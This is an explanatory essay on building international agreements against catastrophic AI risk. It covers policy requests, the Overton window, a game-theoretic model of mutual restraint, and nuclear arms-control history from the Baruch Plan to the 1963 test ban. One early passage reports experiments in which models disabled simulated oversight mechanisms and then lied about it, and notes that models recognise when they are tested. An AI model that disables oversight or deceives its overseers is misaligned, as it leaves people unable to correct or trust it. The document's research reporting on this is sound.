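# Building international cooperation on catastrophic AI risk: advocacy, the Overton window and the precedents from arms control

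## What is asked of governments, and what the Overton window is

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that the most advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Some researchers, campaigners, AI company staff and officials want states to agree to limit or supervise such AI jointly. The agreements would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all mental tasks. No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system may become. Politicians in several countries would first have to be willing to propose one, and campaigners often describe this obstacle using the Overton window, a term from an American think tank. They also point to the agreements that states reached, or failed to reach, on nuclear and biological weapons.

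### The risk and the dispute over its size

Catastrophic AI risk covers misuse, loss of control and conflict. In misuse, a person or group uses AI to cause mass harm, for example by building a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. In loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes passive cases, in which people cede control themselves. Conflict is a risk because AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely, according to the international security research that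 Hatz (2025) reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe is a matter of convention. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* set it at more than 10% of the world's population.

Experts disagree widely about the odds of an AI catastrophe. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Of the 1,321 who answered that wording, half gave 5% or less, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those of an audience at Harvard, whose mean before the event was 50.5%. That audience had chosen to attend, and the wording and year also differed, so the gap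 mostly shows how much estimates vary with who is asked.

Prominent individuals have given figures of their own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25%. These are personal beliefs that nobody can check. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, publicly rejected their warnings. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio took this disagreement as a sign of great uncertainty, and he thought that uncertainty was reason enough for more research when the stakes are so high.

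The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three questions on which experts disagree: whether AI will become able to undermine human control, whether it will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy it where it has the access to do damage. Some laboratory evidence bears on the first two. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and competently pursued the wrong goal, going to the old spot.

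The report concluded overall that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, partly because agents failed at long tasks. Its evidence stops in December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some programming jobs of about half an hour. By late 2026 they often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that reason for reassurance is out of date.

The measurements themselves are also weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scores existing studies on whether each test measures the property it is meant to measure, covers the whole of that property, and would give the same result outside the laboratory. It reaches a verdict of "weak plausibility", which it attributes to the immaturity of evaluation science and explicitly not to a finding that the risk is low. Better tests may not settle the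 matter soon, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Governments therefore have to decide before the evidence is conclusive, at the risk of entrenching measures that do not work if they act early or of being too late if they wait.

### Six requests, in rising order

The mildest request is that states share information about incidents. Ortega (2025), one of the works in Hatz's review, uses the reporting systems of nuclear power and civil aviation as a model and recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. That proposal is for domestic regulation; in an international version, governments would pass the reports to one another. Common testing is a bigger request, since states must agree on what to measure and then let someone measure it. Going by the *Singapore Consensus*, such tests might track whether a system can replicate itself,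 resists shutdown, or can improve the software built around it.

Secrecy complicates even these two requests. Ding (2024), whose work Hatz also covers, studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

A red line is a specific behaviour or use of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for internationally agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A red line need not limit how fast AI is developed. For example, a state could agree to ban AI that copies itself without permission while continuing to train ever stronger models.

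Under pacing, states would slow the growth of frontier AI's capabilities without stopping development. World leaders at the UN called for something like it later that month. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and added that the urgency required practical solutions. A pause is a temporary halt to training models above a stated level. The same institute asked for one in an open letter of March 2023, which Bengio signed, to allow time to study the risks and write rules.

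Prohibition is the strongest measure asked of governments. It would ban building superintelligence, either indefinitely or until stated conditions are met. Miotti (2026) called for prohibition in the *TIME* article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* and urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

Each request would have a state give up more than the last, and most would also require it to know more about its rivals. A government can publish an incident report without caring much whether others do the same, but it is unlikely to stop training its best models without knowing whether its rivals will stop too.

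### The Overton window

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. He never wrote down his best-known idea, according to an essay in The New Republic, so the definition comes from his colleagues. They say the idea began as an answer to prospective donors, who wanted to know why they should fund a think tank, which passes no laws, when they could give to a candidate. By the Mackinac Center's account, Overton replied that politicians can pass only a narrow set of ideas at any time, and that a think tank can change the set. He called this range the window of political possibilities and built a cardboard mock-up of a brochure with a sliding window. The brochure was too expensive to produce, Joseph Lehman recalls in the Mackinac Center's *Larry Reed and Joe Lehman on the Overton Window and Joe Overton*. After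 Overton died in 2003, his colleagues named the window after him.

Russell (2006), the Center's first article on the Overton window for general readers, describes an upright yardstick marked with every possible policy on one issue, from one extreme to the other. Lehman (2009) adds that Overton ordered the policies from less free at the bottom to more free at the top so that nobody would confuse the scale with left and right. The window is the range of neighbouring policies that are politically possible, meaning that a politician can support them and still win re-election. In Michigan in the 1980s, it included minor changes to the rules on home schooling but not charter schools. Twenty years later, politicians could safely support charter schools, but proposing new restrictions on home schooling had become politically dangerous.

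On this account, politicians react to the window and rarely move it. Lehman writes that social change comes first, then political change, then policy. *The New Republic* credits Overton with the sharper tactic of arguing openly for something unthinkable so that other radical ideas start to look normal. Russell and Lehman, by contrast, write about research, education and persuasion. Arguing for the unthinkable resembles what scholars of social movements call the radical flank effect, in which a movement's extremists change how much support its moderates get. Whether extremists have that effect is a separate empirical question.

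For AI policy, it is more useful to define the Overton window slightly differently, as the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without others treating that politician as extreme. People confuse it with several related ideas. Majority opinion is a measure of how many people favour a policy. Salience is how much importance people give an issue relative to others, and a voter can favour strict limits on AI without ever basing a vote on them. Agenda-setting concerns which subjects officials attend to. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that a subject gets its chance when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. He called this a "policy window", meaning a brief opportunity for action rather than a range of acceptable policies. A focusing event, which Thomas Birkland studied in *After Disaster*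 (1997), is a sudden, visible event, such as an oil spill, that draws public and official attention to a problem. An AI disaster could put AI at the top of every agenda without making prohibition an acceptable position for politicians.

Suppose that 65% of voters tell pollsters they want superintelligence banned, but no politician will propose it. In the Mackinac Center's standard explanation, the window holds policies that society widely accepts as legitimate options. The ban would seem to fall inside it, which leaves the politicians' silence unexplained. The Center's account of the donors suggests one possible explanation. It describes politicians as bound by what is popular "or at least their sense of it", so they may simply misread the voters. Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet and is quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*, thought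 politicians themselves set the limit, with acceptable discourse "limited by supply, not demand".

The wording about extremeness at least gives observers a test. If colleagues and journalists would dismiss the first politician to propose the ban as too extreme, it is outside the window, whatever the polls show. If they would barely react, it is inside, and something else is preventing its adoption, perhaps low public attention or fear of falling behind another country. Michigan's politicians went against apparent public opinion in 2023, when the legislature repealed a law that let workers decline to support a union. Lehman says polls still showed that people disliked compulsory support, but he had campaigned for the law and is not a neutral source.

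The main criticism of the concept is that it describes shifts after the fact without explaining them. The Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025) unintentionally provides an example. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a driver killed her daughter, the group lobbied for decades, and all 50 states now have tough penalties. The article attributes this change to a shift in the window, but that only restates the outcome, which is explained by Lightner's lobbying and whatever else changed people's minds. The Center also infers that alcohol prohibition must have been inside the window because it passed, so using the window to explain why it passed would be circular.

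An essay in *The New Republic* made a related complaint during the 2016 presidential campaign. It argued that the concept describes the activists who supposedly move the window but explains little about the voters whose opinions change. Donald Trump did not need to shift a consensus, because a bloc of voters already wanted what he proposed. A divided country may also have a separate window for each party instead of a single national one.

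The Overton window is a useful label for things one can observe, such as what politicians dare to say in public and the consequences they face for saying it. Showing that a campaign moved the window requires evidence of those things from before and after the campaign, and some reason to credit the campaign over other causes. The idea also depends on competitive elections, which China's leaders do not face, and an agreement on frontier AI would almost certainly need China.

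### Why one state's restraint depends on another's

A policy can be politically acceptable at home and still fail, because the value of restraint to one state depends on what its rival does. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. If at least one races, both also lose R, the expected damage from a catastrophe (its probability multiplied by the damage it would do).

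| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −R, B: 5 − R |
| A races | A: 5 − R, B: −R | A: 2 − R, B: 2 − R |

If A knows that B will show restraint, A gets 4 by doing the same and 5 − R by racing, so restraint is the better choice only if R is at least 1. Below that, each state gains by cheating even if it fully trusts the other. If A knows that B will race, A loses R whatever it does, and racing brings in an extra 2. Mutual racing is therefore stable however large R is, so two governments can each have good reason to keep racing even when both expect disaster.

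In practice A does not know whether B will restrain, so it assigns that a probability p. Restraining is then worth 4p − (1 − p)R to A, and racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) − R. Restraining is better by p(1 + R) − 2, so A should restrain only if p is at least 2/(1 + R). With R at 2, A must think B is at least two-thirds likely to restrain. If each side thinks the other is only 50% likely to restrain, both race and get 0, when both could have restrained and got 4.

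Warnings about AI affect R. If scientists persuade A's leaders that R is 4 rather than 2, the confidence they need falls from 67% to 40%. Verification, the means by which parties check that the others comply, affects p. Neither can replace the other. If R is 0.5, perfect inspection achieves nothing, because a state would still rather race even if it were sure its rival would hold back. R is each government's own estimate, so if A's leaders are frightened but believe that B's leaders are not, they will expect B to race, and their fear alone will not make them stop.

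The example is heavily simplified. There are more than two states, they meet repeatedly and can punish cheating, and companies do most of the AI development. One side may be ahead, states can restrain themselves a little or a lot, and two states racing may be more dangerous than one. Stafford and colleagues (2022) built a richer model, which Hatz summarises, and found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. They also found that spending on safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner. Political scientists also have formal theories of why arms control is rare even when both sides would gain from it.

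### What nuclear history can show

People who want an AI agreement often answer such pessimism with historical precedents. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now govern AI too. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü once led the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

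Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She argues that most uses of the comparison do not require the two technologies to be alike, which answers the usual objection that they are too different. One such use is borrowing vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapted the Cold War term "mutual assured destruction" into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a situation in which rivals refrain from a bid for superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's.

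They also look at failures. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, serves as a warning against any scheme that locks in one country's lead. Ord (2022) takes Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project as a warning that a leading AI developer cannot count on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the last moment.

The third use is to widen the range of policies people will consider. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt in the 1940s, and that precedent makes it easier today to discuss, for example, an international monopoly over AI chips. This use of history is an attempt to move the Overton window. It provides thin evidence, because a failed proposal by serious people shows only that the idea is thinkable. Hatz also selected works that set out to learn from the nuclear case,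 so her sample leans towards scholars who found it instructive.

The differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter most when someone wants to copy an institution. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology and need rare physical material, while AI is software with uses across the whole economy. Private companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled the early nuclear work. AI also changes faster than treaties do. Several of the works answer that inspectors could count the specialised chips that AI needs, much as they count uranium. Sastry and colleagues (2024), who favour controls on chips, concede that chips emit no radiation by which to detect them, and that a trained model, once released, can spread without the chips. Historians of the subject also caution that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can test which decisions mattered.

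The last difference concerns R. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government in 1945 what the new weapon did, but AI has produced no comparable shared shock. Even after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that it did so because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

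## 1944–1949: the failed attempt at international control of atomic energy

The Baruch Plan followed two years of debate, which physicists had begun in secret before anyone had tested a bomb. Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and to start talks on what people soon called international control, meaning joint regulation of atomic weapons and of the materials and science behind them. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he predicted an arms race and asked for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that he did not explain how control would work. Their study is the fullest attempt to draw lessons from the episode for technologies such as AI.

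Bohr persuaded neither Churchill nor Roosevelt. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt disliked disagreeing with people to their faces, so Bohr left their meeting believing he had impressed him, but Roosevelt saw him mainly as a possible security risk.

Scientists inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, made similar arguments the next year. In June 1945 a committee at its Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, warned that the United States could not keep its lead for long. The Franck Report argued mainly that if America built the bomb in secret and then dropped it on a city without warning, other countries would hardly believe its later promises to give the weapon up. The committee proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island instead. The government's scientific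 advisers, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer, answered that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, a member of the Franck committee, had lobbied Washington in 1939 to start a bomb programme. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender, but Truman never saw the petition.

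### The atomic scientists' campaign and the polls

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 ended the secrecy that had kept the scientists from campaigning. Local groups from the project's laboratories formed a federation that autumn, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. About thirty of its members went to Washington between October and December to lobby, brief journalists and give speeches. The Chicago group launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December. *One World or None*, a cheap book of essays by Bohr, Einstein, Oppenheimer, Szilard and others, came out in March 1946 and sold about 100,000 copies. In one essay, the physicist Philip Morrison described what a single bomb would do to New York.

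The scientists put much of their effort into arguing against the popular belief in an "atomic secret", a formula that would let the Soviet Union build a bomb if spies got hold of it. They explained that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was assembling the industry, money and skill. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that this had limited effect, partly because General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, kept talking about the secret.

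Polls found mixed opinions. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the atomic bomb with other countries, yet 90% thought other countries would soon have the bomb anyway. In October, 67% wanted the great powers, including Russia, to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported international control through the UN Security Council, the kind of institution that might make such a promise believable. People who campaign on a poll showing support for a ban should probably also ask the public about inspectors.

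In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for international control, and in December Stalin agreed to a UN commission on the subject. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, domestic pressure had pushed Truman to commit himself before his secretary of state, James Byrnes, could ask Moscow for anything in return.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

The United States now needed a proposal. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Three others were company executives. The fifth, Oppenheimer, taught the rest the physics and wrote much of the text. The resulting document, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal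 report.

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system that would enforce a ban on atomic weapons, but they gave up on it. The basic problem was dual use. Power stations and bombs rely on the same mines, enrichment plants and reactors for most of the production process, so an inspector at a lawful reactor would have to work out what its owner intended to do with the plutonium. No single checkpoint was reliable, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from ore to weapon. They would also have to know as much as the people they were watching, because they could not search intelligently for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of.

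Staffing the inspections also looked hopeless. One plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a job and compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. Worst of all, as long as each country ran its own plants, suspecting a rival of cheating would give it a strong reason to cheat too.

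Their alternative was to have an international body own whatever was dangerous. The argument went roughly as follows.

1. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can yield explosive material too, but only with a fair amount of uranium to begin with. Rich deposits of both occur only in special geological conditions, so control can begin at the mine.
2. An activity is dangerous if it solves one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which are getting the raw material, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and turning these into a weapon. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would have a monopoly of all such activities. Countries and companies could still do the rest under licence, including medical research and some kinds of power generation.
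3. Inspection then becomes much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation whatever its purpose, and other countries need not wait for proof that the ore is going into bombs.
4. The Authority would also do research, even on explosives. Otherwise it would fall behind the people it was supposed to catch, and good scientists would not want to work for it.
5. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. The consultants admitted that it could not defend a plant against the country around it. But if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs.

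The last step deals with the fear of being the only one to show restraint. In the earlier two-state example, a state that restrained itself while its rival raced got 0, minus the expected damage R. Suppose that having plants on its own soil raises the 0 to 1. The confidence the state needs in its rival then falls from 2/(1 + R) to 1/R, or from two-thirds to a half when R is 2. This is an improvement, but the state must still trust its rival a good deal.

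One of the plan's two weak parts was "denaturing", mixing another isotope into reactor fuel so that it could produce power but not explode. Denaturing allowed the consultants to leave some power reactors in national hands. They conceded that a country could remove the added isotope, and guessed that turning the fuel of one such reactor into a few bombs might take two or three years. Other scientists and Groves objected soon after publication. By June even Baruch was telling the UN that the public had overestimated denaturing. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out.

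The plan's other weakness was the transition to international control. Barnard and colleagues held that the order of the steps would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether it would work, so they left the order to negotiators. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, added in its covering letter that the plan did not require America to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date. The committee saw even the disclosures needed for the talks as a drawback, since they might save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year programme.

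### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko offered

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and insisted on making policy himself. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, kept the Authority and its control of dangerous plants. On Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, it gave private industry more room in mining and refining. It also added a good deal about punishment.

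Baruch wanted penalties fixed in advance for offences such as seizing one of the Authority's plants, which he thought might give a country a bomb within 12 months. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto punishment by the Security Council. Baruch insisted that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

Baruch also settled when America would disarm, which the consultants had left open. It would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Meanwhile, one of the Authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had also put raw materials first, although Zaidi and Dafoe list the early survey among Baruch's hawkish changes. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had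 only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that America was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game.

American newspapers liked the speech. Delegates approved too, although many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", as *Time*'s *International Faces to the Sun* reported.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order. Countries would sign a ban on making or using atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko softened his position on punishment in July, telling a committee that the Security Council could impose sanctions. He also said that no inspection could guarantee peace. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had also thought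 inspection insufficient, but they concluded that countries must hand over their plants, while Gromyko wanted to rely on cooperation.

The negotiators then spent months debating the veto, which probably mattered little. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, up to war, and no vote in the Security Council would stop them. Baruch could hardly drop the issue, having told Americans so often that it was essential.

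At the end of December 1946 the commission adopted a report along American lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report included a ban on atomic weapons only as part of a wider control treaty. A press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reports that Gromyko was still demanding an early, separate ban on the day of the vote. The report then went to the Security Council, where Moscow did have a veto, so its abstention was enough to defeat the plan.

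The talks took much longer to end. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, follows them through two more reports, the last of which recorded a stalemate in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the negotiators suspended their discussions that November.

### Why the attempt failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Whether better American diplomacy could have made a difference depends on which causes mattered most, and historians disagree about that.

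The hardest obstacle to overcome was Stalin's determination to have the bomb. He committed himself to building one after August 1945, opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and seems not to have been much afraid of an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Such a late recollection is weak evidence, but documents from Stalin's own files support it. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, which collects them, describes Stalin and his foreign minister as following the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating, which would mean that the obstacle was partly Stalin himself.

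Other writers put more of the blame on Washington. Shane Maddock, in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), regards the Baruch Plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. Wu faults the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The order of the stages is the best evidence for this view. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why America could go on making bombs through most of the process, and it was a fair question. (Beijing has since made a similar charge about an American plan to slow AI.)

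A fairer sequence would have been hard to find, though. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. The worry was reasonable, since several American generals favoured a preventive war and even Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and peace campaigner, called for threatening one. If America had disarmed first, it would have faced a much larger Soviet army in Europe without the weapon it was counting on. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan might have left both sides tolerably safe once the plants were spread around the world, but nobody had a way of reaching that point that was safe for both, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that one existed.

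Secrecy did its damage mainly on the American side. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, had told the secretary of war in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Groves's estimate rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so most people who doubted it could not examine his reasons. Anyone who expected a twenty-year monopoly would see little danger in letting talks fail. Secrecy also confused the military. In January 1946, planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that would need 196 bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven.

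Domestic politics explains much of why the American offer hardened. In February 1946 news of a Soviet spy ring broke, possibly leaked by Groves, and support for sharing anything with Moscow dropped. Truman picked Baruch to satisfy Congress and soon regretted it. Scientists may have examined the American plan for international control so little because they were busy with a fight over whether civilians or the army should control atomic energy at home. The historian Barton Bernstein found that they gave that fight far more thought in 1946 than the international plan.

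None of this would have changed Stalin's mind. On the available evidence, even a better offer would probably have failed because of his determination, but the sequence explains why he could refuse this one with so little damage to his reputation. This conclusion is firmer for the American side than for the Soviet side, because Zaidi and Dafoe worked mostly from histories of American policy and say that much less has been written about the Soviet side.

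### How long the opening lasted

For a few months the United States officially proposed to hand its bomb plants to an international body. No serious politician would have suggested this for any other weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the proposal to fear of the bomb, the fresh memory of a terrible war, the new international institutions of 1945 and the prestige of the scientists.

The evidence does not cleanly separate these causes. However, Bohr and the Franck committee made much the same case for international control before Hiroshima as scientists made after it. Leaders ignored it the first time but had adopted the principle by November 1945. This suggests that the bombing probably opened the Overton window, although the end of secrecy also let scientists make their case in public for the first time.

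The scientists' clearest contribution was the plan itself, which officials could not have written without Oppenheimer, but it came late. So few people had known about the bomb that serious work on control began only after Hiroshima, and the Acheson–Lilienthal report was not ready until March 1946. By then the spy scandal had broken and Churchill had given his "Iron Curtain" speech. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of the year the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. *The Spectator* (1946) wrote a week after Baruch spoke that the first horror was wearing off and people wanted to forget. By this reckoning, the opening lasted about ten months, and the detailed proposal was not ready until seven of them had passed.

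Support within the government was also shallower than it looked. Some officials backed international control because it was popular, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame. Others were about to leave office and had little to lose. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest appeal for a deal with the Soviet Union just before he retired. A politician's public support for a radical plan shows that the plan has become respectable, but it is poor evidence that the politician would make the sacrifices it required.

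Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), whose paper is in Hatz's review, nevertheless revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea for new technologies. They concede that it would greatly limit states' sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

The 1946 negotiations don't show how states would respond if asked to forgo a weapon that none of them had yet built. The United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union was three years from testing one, so any deal had to make the Americans give up their weapons and the Soviets stop shortly before they had their own. Bohr's appeal in 1944 came closer to the case that AI campaigners have in mind, because no state had a bomb yet, but the United States was well on the way to one and the Soviet Union was already spying on the American project.

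## 1954–1991: from the test ban to missile reductions

After the Soviet test of 1949, nobody could hope to prevent states from having the bomb. In the 1950s campaigners settled on the smaller demand that states stop test explosions. A test ban was also easier to check than anything proposed in 1946, because a bomb that explodes in the open air sends debris and pressure waves across borders, and a rival can detect them without sending inspectors.

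### Fallout and the campaign against testing

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Bravo was a focusing event, and unlike Hiroshima it harmed bystanders in peacetime. About 30 million Japanese signed petitions against hydrogen bombs, and within weeks of the explosion India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to testing.

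Bertrand Russell, who had talked in the 1940s of threatening the Soviet Union with war, now looked for scientists from both blocs to sign a joint warning. He read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, who had agreed to it a week before he died. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They argued that a ban on the weapons would not hold if war broke out, because both sides would start making them again, but that it would still ease the fear of surprise attack if each side believed the other had sincerely carried it out.

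The signatories also called for a conference of scientists. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, paid for one in July 1957 in his home village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists came, including three from the Soviet Union. The Pugwash conferences became a regular private channel for government advisers to discuss technical questions, including how to detect a nuclear test.

Linus Pauling, an American chemist and Nobel laureate, campaigned publicly against nuclear testing, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against it signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, replied that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. The two men's claims were more compatible than they sounded, because a risk too small for any one person to notice could still kill thousands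 when spread over nearly three billion people. This assumes that low doses do harm in proportion to their size, which nobody could confirm by measurement.

In St Louis, a citizens' committee and local universities used baby teeth to show how much fallout children were absorbing. Strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions, behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and then into children's bones and teeth. The committee began asking parents for baby teeth in 1958 and eventually collected about 320,000. Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed strontium-90 rising steadily in children born during the 1950s. People usually quote a later finding, that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 as those born in 1950, but this cannot have influenced the 1963 treaty because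 those children didn't lose their baby teeth until years afterwards.

The test ban is a good case for studying the Overton window because politicians' reactions to it are on record. When Adlai Stevenson proposed a halt to hydrogen bomb tests during the 1956 presidential campaign, Vice President Richard Nixon called the idea "catastrophic nonsense", and Stevenson lost heavily. Less than two years later, in August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. The campaign against testing probably contributed, since Eisenhower's secretary of state argued in private that testing was losing America support abroad. Moscow had also added pressure in March by announcing its own halt, just after finishing a series of tests. Eisenhower's new scientific advisers also told him that a ban could be policed.

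### Earthquakes, explosions and the number of inspections

That advice went to a meeting in Geneva in the summer of 1958, where experts from eight countries, four from each bloc, worked out what a detection system could do. They agreed on a network of 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. Explosions in the air would be easy to detect even at one kiloton, less than a tenth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Underground tests would be harder to identify because they can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The experts estimated that the network would leave between 20 and 100 seismic events a year that could be either earthquakes or tests of about five kilotons, and someone would have to visit the site to find out which.

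Within months this agreement began to break down. New data from American underground tests suggested that the experts had been too optimistic. The American physicist Albert Latter then calculated that exploding a bomb in a very large underground cavity might weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300. Digging such a cavity would have been a huge job, but the calculation gave opponents of a ban an argument that was hard to refute without trying the method.

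The negotiators spent the next four years arguing about how many site visits to allow. In 1960 the Americans wanted about 20 a year and the Soviets offered three. Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets had briefly withdrawn their offer of three and then renewed it.

A made-up case shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose there are 50 suspicious events in a year and inspectors pick sites at random. If one event is a real test, three visits catch it 6% of the time and seven visits 14%, so a state that needed only one secret test would have had little to fear from either number. If ten are tests, three visits catch at least one about 50% of the time and seven visits about 81%, so a state that needed a whole series would have run a serious risk under both. Real inspectors would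 also have had other intelligence to guide them. The two sides were therefore closer than the argument suggested, but Kennedy doubted that he could get two-thirds of the Senate to accept fewer than about six inspections.

The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote it in Moscow in less than two weeks that July. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each party could monitor from outside the others' territory. In the earlier two-state example, a state had to guess the probability p that its rival would hold back. Under the treaty, it could detect a violation within days and resume its own tests, so a wrong guess did little harm.

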